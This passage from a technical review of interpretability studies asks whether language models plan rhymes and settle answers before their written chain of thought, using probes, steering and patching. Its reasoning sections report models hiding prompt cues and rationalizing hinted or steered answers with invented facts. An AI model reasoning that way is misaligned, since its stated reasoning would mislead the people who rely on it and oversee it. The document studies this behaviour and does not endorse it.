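Steering changed the line earlier than sampling did in the 8B and 14B models, even with greedy decoding, but not in the 0.6B and 1.7B models. Sampling noise can't explain a difference between two greedy lines, so the early words in the larger models must depend on the features that Hanna and Ameisen changed.

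That dependence is weaker than backward planning. The measure stops at the first different token and does not depend on whether the new words suit the new rhyme. If "Hope" and "Yet" are almost equally likely to be the first word, a slight disturbance could switch them and make the whole line count as different. A control with a random vector would test for this.

The trend with model size may also be partly due to using the effect of sampling as the baseline for steering. If each sampled token independently matched the greedy one with probability 0.7, a long sampled line would share on average about 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 tokens with the greedy line before diverging. With a probability of 0.9, it would share nine. If the larger models are more confident, their sampled lines would diverge later, so the same amount of steering would more easily exceed the effect of sampling.

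### Regenerating the last word without the first line

Maar and colleagues tested for preparation in a different way. If a model writes toward a rhyme, the second line should make that rhyme more likely even for a reader who has never seen the first line. They used ten rhyme families, meaning groups of words that rhyme with each other, such as words in "-ight". For each family they had 20 test lines, and each model wrote 50 continuations per line. The test has four steps:

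1. Take the second line of each couplet and discard the first.
2. Remove the last word of the second line.
3. Have the same model write a new last word.
4. Count how often the new word belongs to the rhyme family of the discarded first line.

Some of these matches will occur by chance, because lines of verse often end in "-ight" words anyway. Maar and colleagues therefore counted how often the new word belonged to each of the other nine families and used the average as the chance rate. Since each family is the target in turn, a family that is common regardless of the target raises the match rate and the chance rate equally.

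A simplified example shows what the test detects. Suppose a second line about a soaring bird has only two possible middles, "bathed in a golden" and "where true joy will". Without the first line, the model completes "bathed in a golden" with an "-ight" word 30 percent of the time and "where true joy will" with an "-ight" word 2 percent of the time. After a first line ending in "-ight", a model that ignores the rhyme until the last word writes the two middles equally often, while a model that plans might write "bathed in a golden" 80 percent of the time.

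| Lines tested | Share with the golden middle | New last word in "-ight" |
|---|---|---|
| Improvising model, all lines | 50% | 16% |
| Planning model, all lines | 80% | 24% |
| Improvising model, only lines that rhymed | 60% | 19% |

The last row assumes that the improvising model finds a rhyme 90 percent of the time after the golden middle and 60 percent of the time after the other one. Keeping only the couplets that rhyme would then make an improvising model appear to have prepared for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues avoided this by also keeping the couplets that didn't rhyme.

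All 23 models regenerated the correct rhyme family more often than chance. When Maar and colleagues steered the models toward a different family, the models regenerated that family from the new lines at close to the usual rate. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

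This is good evidence that the words before the rhyme are related to it, but the poem's subject could explain the relation. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about stars in the dark may naturally end in "light" or "bright". A model could write such a line without taking the rhyme into account, and the chance rate would not correct for that.

The steering results weaken this objection, because the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes. But Maar and colleagues calculated each steering vector from 85 first lines per rhyme family, so the average for "-ight" may include some of the shared meaning of "night", "light" and "bright" as well as their sound. Steering toward words about light that don't rhyme with "light", such as "sun" and "dawn", would help separate meaning from sound. If these vectors also produced lines that could easily end in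 "light", meaning would be at least partly responsible for the steering effect.

### A plan or a different cue?

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all 23 models by steering them at the last word of the first line. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the models rhymed without steering, except in two base models that already rhymed poorly.

However, the last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so steering the hidden state at "wing" toward "-ight" may have the same effect as ending that line with "light". The model would then rhyme with "light" whether it chose its rhyming word early or at the last moment.

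Ma and Rui ran patching experiments on five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as lines ending in "silent doom" and "silent dread". In one test, they replaced the hidden states at "doom" in every layer with those from "dread". Everything the model computes afterward is then almost the same as if the first line had ended in "dread", so the patch's success is little evidence of when the model chooses a rhyme.

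The line break is a better place to test, because the token there is identical in both prompts. Ma and Rui first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did much better at the line break than at the words that followed it. They also did far better than probes on ordinary text at the same distance, which did no better than guessing from token frequencies. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the line break and the next token grew from 11 points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion.

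Ma and Rui then patched the states at the line break to test whether the models used the information the probes had found. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers. Each figure comes from 100 lines.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
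| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied heavily on the line break. The other models evidently used the last word of the first line to produce the rhyme, even though the largest of them also had information about the rhyme at the line break. The probes may have been detecting that last word, since a hidden state at the line break can contain information about it that the model never uses there.

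Patching a single layer of Gemma-3-27B changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of lines (confidence interval 48 to 78 percent). The last word mattered most in the early layers. Around layer 30, its influence dropped sharply and the line break's influence rose.

Ma and Rui traced this transfer to attention heads, the parallel units in a layer that each draw on earlier positions differently. They picked heads that attended strongly from the line break to the last word, then tested them in two stages. In the first, they replaced only the state at the last word and saved the chosen heads' outputs at the line break. In the second, they ran the original prompt and inserted only those saved outputs.

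Five heads were enough to change the rhyme in 57 percent of lines, which is about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. The 90 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with random heads is clear.

Steering experiments also support the patching result for Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui steered this model at the line break, between 85 and 95 percent of its lines took the new rhyme, while the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models did not respond. Maar and colleagues likewise found a pronounced effect of steering at the line break only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. The Gemma2 9B result does not conflict with Ma and Rui's findings, because they did not test any Gemma 2 models.

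### A sound or a word?

The state at the line break in these two models could still be a copy of the cue, since it may hold only the sound to rhyme with. But a feature that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma2 9B suggests that the state is not just carried over from the previous word. The feature responds to words ending in "-ight" and to the line break after a first line that ends in one. In a sample of 100 couplets, it was systematically inactive at the line break after the second line, which also ended in an "-ight" word but left no further rhyme due.

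Even so, a model that has settled on a rhyme sound has not necessarily chosen a word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "night" and "light", which satisfy the same rhyme. Steering at the line break changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B. The effect was weaker than that of steering between rhyme families, and the documented test used only one first line. Still, the Gemma3 27B result is the closest that an open model comes to Haiku's choice between "rabbit" and "habit".

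Maar and colleagues also looked at when Gemma2 9B uses the rhyme. Two attention heads drew on the last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they affected the next token only at certain points, usually toward the end of the line. In four couplets, replacing the outputs of these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering. Similarly, in Qwen-3 the rhyming sound is available from the start but mostly affects the last part of the line.

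### The line break in small models

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) appears to replicate the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B, using poems that stopped just before their final rhyme. Suppressing features for the expected rhyme and injecting one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position.

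But the position was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme, where an intervention can simply promote the next word. In a correction added in July 2026, Jacopin points out this difference and states that the line break has no causal effect in the models tested.

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin let small models write the whole final line after an intervention at the line break. In the clearest case, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. A feature can therefore promote a word without being a plan to use it later.

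The transcoder features might have been the wrong ones to change, so Jacopin also replaced the model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The models had between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, and Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how far the Haiku finding generalizes, not as a refutation. The result also fits the near-zero effects that Ma and Rui found at the line break in small models.

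### How far the results conflict

Many of the disagreements disappear when we compare the same position and ask the same question about the words before the rhyme.

| Model | Position changed | New ending appeared | Did the earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | 70% | Yes, in published examples |
| Gemma-3-27B | Line break | 63% | Yes, by the regeneration test |
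| Qwen-3 8B and 14B | End of the first line | About 40% | No better than the original line |
| Four models up to 2.6B | Line break | Under 1% | Not applicable |

The evidence for Gemma-3-27B comes from two papers. Ma and Rui's patching experiments measured only the rhyme, and their prompts already included the first three words of the second line. Maar and colleagues let the model write the whole line, and their measures of preparation were about as high when they steered at the line break as at the last word. Apart from Haiku, the evidence for lookahead in couplets is therefore strongest for this model, although the objection about shared meaning still applies.

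The findings conflict most directly on Qwen-3. Maar and colleagues found that its lines set up their rhymes more than chance would predict, while Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines set up the new rhyme no better than the original lines do. Both could be right, because the regeneration test removes the first line and any steering, so it can detect even a slight preference in the remaining words. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, both are present and could hide that preference. Their method also missed some rhyme features, so the steering may have changed the sound without changing everything that normally shapes the line. Running both tests on the same steered lines would show which explanation is right.

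The two papers also set different standards for planning. Maar and colleagues count steering at the cue as evidence of forward planning if it changes the later rhyme. A model that looks back for the rhyme at the last moment would pass by that standard. Their regeneration test is stricter, but a small average shift toward the right rhyme family is enough to pass it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for a clear advantage in the steered line, and a model that prepares only its last two or three words might not show one.

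Differences between models are probably also real. Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and Llama-3 70B doesn't, although the Llama model is more than twice as large, so size alone can't explain the difference. Ma and Rui leave open whether the architecture or the training is responsible. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, which may handle rhyme differently.

A stronger experiment would keep the cue fixed and vary only which of two rhyming words the model is steered toward. After a first line ending in "tight", for example, a researcher could steer the model at the line break toward "night" in some runs and "light" in others, using plain sampling and keeping every line. The researcher would then remove the first line and the last word of the second, stop steering, and have the model complete the second line. If the model ended lines steered toward "night" with "night"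 more often than it did lines steered toward "light", the state at the line break would have influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, making a particular ending more likely. The shared sound could not explain the difference, but the researcher would still need to rule out a general shift in subject toward darkness.

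## Is the answer fixed before the written reasoning?

When a model starts the second line of a couplet, the rhyme is only about eight tokens away, but when it starts a chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering a question), the answer can be hundreds or thousands of tokens away.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. They put cues favoring a wrong answer into prompts, for example by making (A) the correct option in every worked example. The models often gave the favored answer and wrote explanations that supported it without mentioning the cue.

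### An early guess or a lasting cue

In an online discussion of this result, one of the authors suggested that a model may represent a guess at the answer before it starts explaining, which then biases the explanation. The author thought this effect was probably limited, because the decisive errors often came near the end. The model would reason normally, then add a caveat or make a mistake that led to the favored answer.

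A reader asked which decoding rule the researchers had used and suggested, as another explanation, that the cue might make the correct answer very unlikely at the final token. Many sampled texts would then end in the wrong answer even if the model had no representation of that answer at the end of the prompt. The reader still thought an early guess was more likely to be the main cause. The author replied that they had used standard top-p sampling, with one explanation per question, but did not follow the reader's argument.

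A low probability at the final token could explain the wrong answers, but not the reasoning before them. If the cue affected only the last token, the model would reason normally and then state a conclusion that didn't follow. The cue must therefore influence earlier sentences too. It can do this even if the model hasn't guessed the answer early, because the cue stays in the prefix and every later token can depend on it directly.

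If the first error in an explanation tends to come near the end, the cue's influence probably grows as the answer approaches. A constant chance of error would put more first errors near the beginning. For example, if each of five sentences had a 20 percent chance of going wrong when the earlier ones hadn't, the first error would fall in the first sentence in 20 percent of texts and in the fifth in only 8 percent (0.8⁴ × 0.2).

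Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Catching rationalization in the act*, but used greedy decoding, so the results did not depend on random draws. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favored a certain option, and tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a response as motivated if the model chose the hinted option but chose a different one without the hint. They kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

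Probes on the hidden state just before the reasoning predicted motivated responses about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the finished reasoning. This is evidence that the prompt largely determines whether the model will follow a hint. But a model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it is uncertain about the question, so a probe could succeed by detecting that uncertainty.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had favored. The probes worked well at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle, and improved again toward the end. This pattern fits the remark about late errors but doesn't rule out an early guess, because the last few sentences can still draw on the hidden states from the prompt.

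### Predicting the answer from the end of the prompt

Cox and colleagues looked for answers in prompts that contained no hint. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: spotting anachronisms, checking a logical deduction, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible, as in the Mbappé example. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions.

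To build the probe, the researchers took the model's hidden states at the colon that ends the prompt. They averaged the states for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no". They then scored each test question by how closely its hidden state pointed in the direction of this difference. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect separation.

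They also tested how much the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version containing an error that implied the opposite answer. The table gives ranges across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
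|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgments | 0 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 10 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often determine their answer before they reason, but that on logical deduction they work it out while reasoning. The ellipsis test shows that the models can answer without reasoning, but it doesn't show that they already have the answer at the colon. The phrase "So the best answer is:" follows the ellipsis, and a model can work out the answer from the question while it processes those words. On logical deduction, the ellipsis changed none of the 50 answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, yet the probe's AUC for that model was only 0.69.

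Wrong reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, although the probes on that task were almost perfect. Whatever the probe detects at the colon doesn't determine the answer when the text that follows supports the other answer.

### What the probe may have detected

The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, and this randomness limits both the accuracy and the AUC of a probe. If a model gives its favored answer to each question with probability c, and the favored answer is "yes" for half of the questions, the best possible AUC is c. An AUC of 0.99 therefore means that most questions had an almost certain answer.

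Some of these answers are easy to predict from the text alone. One test sentence has a man speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and those two names are enough to predict that a competent model will find an anachronism. A text-only predictor would show how many of the answers are this easy to predict.

The hidden state evidently reflected the model's own judgment, including its mistakes, and not just whether the sentence really was anachronistic. Gemma 2 2B answered 77 percent of these questions correctly, so a probe that detected only the correct answers would match the model's answers only 77 percent of the time. An AUC of 0.997 allows much better predictions than that.

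Han and colleagues found the same for probes applied during reasoning on MMLU. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probes predicted the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct answer 12 percent of the time.

A judgment about a sentence still differs from a plan to give an answer. When Cox and colleagues projected their probe directions onto the vocabulary, the highest-scoring words were general concepts such as "impossible". They think the probes detect concepts like plausibility, which determine the answer in context, rather than a feature that means "my answer is A". Zhang and colleagues likewise found that commitment to an answer was easy to decode within each type of task, but its direction in the hidden states differed between types.

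Rewording the question could show whether a probe detects the planned answer or the sentence's plausibility. In the sports task, "yes" always means plausible. If half of the prompts asked whether the sentence was *implausible*, the probe would track "yes" across both wordings if it detected the planned answer, and plausibility otherwise. Asking about something unrelated, such as the number of people in the sentence, would also help. If the probe still detected plausibility, the model would be representing it without needing it for the answer.

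### Steering while the model reasons

To test whether the models use these directions, Cox and colleagues took questions the models had answered correctly and steered the models toward the opposite answer by adding multiples of the probe's vector at its best layer. For comparison, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's vector.

The probe's vector changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task, and its advantage was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The random vectors also changed many answers, leveling off at around half. We would expect this if a strong disturbance leaves a model guessing between two options.

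Steering often changed the reasoning too. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its answer on that. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to sort the wrong answers into three types:

- **Confabulation:** the model states something false, and its conclusion follows.
- **Non-entailment:** the model states only true things, but its conclusion doesn't follow.
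- **Hallucination:** the model states something false, and its conclusion doesn't follow either.

They argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, since the model has to choose falsehoods that support its conclusion. However, in a random sample of 200 responses used to check the sorting, GPT-5 mini had labeled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. More than half of the responses therefore combined a false premise with a bad inference, which looks more like damaged reasoning.

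The larger problem is that Cox and colleagues added the steering vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, and left the state at the colon unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model uses what the probe found at the colon. Non-entailment would also appear if the vector simply made "no" more likely when the model wrote its answer. They acknowledge this and take no position on whether steering changed an early commitment. They suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase.

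They repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The probe's AUC still exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering with the probe's direction changed hardly any more answers than steering with random vectors, even on anachronisms, where the probe predicted the answer well.

### Decisions about calling a tool

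Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success steering reasoning models. They studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a software tool, such as a weather lookup, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two sets of test prompts. The AUC dropped after about 5 percent of the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probes detected the same decision at the start and end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

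The prompt may again explain part of this result. One of the two sets mixes requests that match an available tool with requests that don't, so a probe could do well by detecting whether a request matches.

The researchers built their steering vector from the states just before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. They report that steering reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and test. At the highest strengths, with reasoning switched on, the range was 11 to 79 percent. Vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model's states.

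Qwen3-4B can also answer without reasoning, which allows a useful comparison.

| Steering of Qwen3-4B at the highest strength | Reversed with reasoning | Reversed without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Toward calling a tool, When2Call prompts | 62% | 29% |
| Away from calling a tool, When2Call prompts | 49% | 18% |
| Toward calling a tool, BFCL prompts | 53% | 27% |
| Away from calling a tool, BFCL prompts | 26% | 20% |

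The vector was up to 2.7 times as effective with reasoning as without it, but with reasoning the researchers were also adding it to several hundred more tokens. If it worked by changing a decision that the model had already made at the end of the prompt, it should work about equally well in both cases. The effects of adding it at each token may accumulate, or the reasoning may amplify a small shift at the start. Steering only at the end of the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

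The same issue affects the finding that models rationalize a reversed decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. On the When2Call prompts, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 reversals toward a tool, and in 53 of these the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call. But the steering vector was also active while the model wrote those inventions, so they may not have been a response to an earlier decision.

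*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found later commitment, with agents typically settling on an action around the middle of their reasoning, after switching preference six times on average. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also found a commitment point partway through the reasoning, with real uncertainty about the answer before it. These results are compatible with good early predictions, because a preference can switch six times and end where it began, but they are harder to reconcile with a decision that is already final when the reasoning starts.

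### A wrong answer about a car wash

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a question that models consistently get wrong. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Across 210 responses, some greedy and most sampled at temperature 0.7, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and letting it reason at length barely helped.

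Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's hidden states, to test whether Qwen3-8B was about to recommend walking or driving. The oracle answered "walk" for only 4 of 23 states from unrelated prompts. For states just before Qwen3-8B wrote its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking and in 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is Qwen3-8B's default, and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

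Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence of commitment before reasoning, because much of the reasoning can come before the recommendation. At the very start of the response, the oracle output "walk" in 6 of the 16 cases. The difference between that rate and 4 of 23 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15 in a one-sided Fisher test).

The six responses that recommended driving also raise doubts about what the oracle detects. If it detected the model's commitment to an answer, it should have output "drive" just before the model did. It may instead have detected that the question generally suggests walking.

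The oracle's answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the states included the model's written recommendation to walk, an open question about what the model would answer got the right reply in 2 of 16 cases, while a question that named the two options got it in 11. If such a tool finds no early answer, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless the same question works on states known to contain the answer.

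### Does difficulty explain the disagreement?

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the final answer was partly present early in the reasoning on some tasks and absent on others. The researchers trained small networks to predict the final answer from single hidden states along the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks.

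In the parity task, the model has to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. Prediction accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit. It then rose to 97 percent for the smaller model and 94 percent for Qwen3-32B. On MMLU and commonsense questions, the predictions were already better than guessing within the first few tokens.

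In the parity task, the prompt fully determines the correct answer and the models nearly always reach it, so random draws can't explain the failure to predict it. The models seem to work out the answer only as they count, though the networks may have failed to detect an early representation in another form.

Xu and colleagues regard the early signal on easier tasks as a vague impression because it gave less accurate answers than the model did when asked to answer without reasoning. That comparison may underestimate how much information the hidden states contain, since the small network had only one state to work with, while the model could process the whole question again as it answered.

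Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, probes predicted the final answer accurately from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, which has harder science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the later reasoning was evidently unnecessary for the answer, but an early answer may not have shaped the content of that reasoning.

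Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues gave DeepSeek models of different sizes the same MMLU questions and could predict the larger models' answers earlier. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the median point of commitment came 32 percent of the way through the reasoning text for the shortest quarter of texts and 60 percent of the way through for the longest quarter.

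A reasonable rule is that an answer is detectable early when the model could have given it without written reasoning. On the synthetic task used by Han and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly 98.7 percent of the time with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the answer no better than chance.

This rule explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, reasoning improved accuracy almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, yet the average AUC was 0.91 for sports and 0.75 for logical deduction. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the highest AUC.

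Early prediction of the answer also depends on the choice of probe. Boppana and colleagues got their early predictions from probes that combine the hidden states of many tokens, while linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance. Han and colleagues tested a probe at the end of the prompt on MMLU, and it scored 26.6 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With a probe that combined states from the whole prefix, they could predict Qwen3-8B's MMLU answers before its reasoning had mentioned any option.

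Question difficulty can also confound probe results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states predict that an answer will be correct. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little predictive power across questions beyond a baseline that included each question's difficulty. They could still help distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question, where difficulty is constant. This comparison is impossible at the end of the prompt, because all responses to a question share the same hidden state at that point.

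### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would start from questions without a settled answer and change only the state at the end of the prompt.

1. **Choose questions whose answers vary.** Sample many responses to each question and keep those where "yes" has a probability between, say, 30 and 70 percent. This leaves room for a shift in either direction.
2. **Predict the answer probability.** Train a probe on other questions to predict how often each question leads to "yes", and compare it with a text-only predictor. Include both wordings of each question, so that "yes" doesn't always mean the same thing.
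3. **Steer only the last prompt token.** Leave every later state free to change in response. As controls, use random vectors of the same length, a vector for an unrelated decision, and the same vector at a neighboring position.
4. **Match the decoding.** Use temperature 1 without truncation, both with and without steering, and count every response, including those without a clear answer.

If responses to a question split evenly and each condition has 1,000 of them, the difference between conditions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a shift of 10 points would be easy to detect. If the shift appeared only with the right vector at the right position, the state at the end of the prompt would have influenced the answer, and the decoding rule could not explain the shift.

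This would not show that the state had influenced the reasoning. To test that, the researchers could swap the reasoning texts between the two conditions and have the model write only the answer. The percentages below are invented to illustrate two possible outcomes.

| State at the end of the prompt | Reasoning text | "Yes" if the reasoning carries the effect | "Yes" if the state acts directly |
|---|---|---|---|
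| Unchanged | Written without steering | 50% | 50% |
| Steered | Written with steering | 70% | 70% |
| Unchanged | Written with steering | 68% | 52% |
| Steered | Written without steering | 52% | 68% |

In the third column, the early state changes the answer by changing the reasoning. If the probe had followed "yes" across both wordings, this result would be good evidence of lookahead. In the fourth column, the early state affects the answer but the reasoning has little effect on it, which is forward planning without backward planning.

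Researchers have run parts of this test. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 61 prompts 20 times each from Qwen2.5-1.5B at temperature 0.7. For 27 of them, the model gave at least two correct and two false completions. A probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted how often each prompt led to a falsehood, with a correlation of 0.78. However, the probe may partly have detected the type of prompt, since prompts with a false premise, for example, nearly always gave mixed results.

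Akarlar also patched hidden states between correct and false completions of the same prompt. At the end of the prompt the two states are identical, so patching there changes nothing and can't test whether that state influences the answer. Patching after the first sampled token turned correct completions false in up to 87.5 percent of trials, and false ones correct in up to 33.3 percent. Akarlar concludes that false completions are easy to trigger and hard to reverse. However, only about 10 percent of completions were correct without patching, so part of the asymmetry may reflect how common false completions were. The completions were short and contained no chain of thought.

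Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, carried out the third step for other behaviors. In models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, steering only the last prompt token often had much of the effect of steering every token. For example, it could make a model refuse a harmful request, and it influenced whether the model put its final answer to a math problem in a box after writing out its reasoning. A change at one position can therefore affect much later text, but Zhu and Zhu did not test whether it can change which answer the model gives.

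The studies of early answers mostly did not use plain sampling. Cox and colleagues used temperature 0.7, Mirtaheri and Belkin used greedy decoding, and Esakkiraja and colleagues collected reasoning texts with each model's recommended settings. These decoding rules may therefore have magnified slight preferences.

Zhu and Zhu leave open how the effect of a single push persists. It could do so through the altered hidden state, which can still affect later tokens, or through the words the model has written since. Exchanging the reasoning texts would also help distinguish these possibilities.
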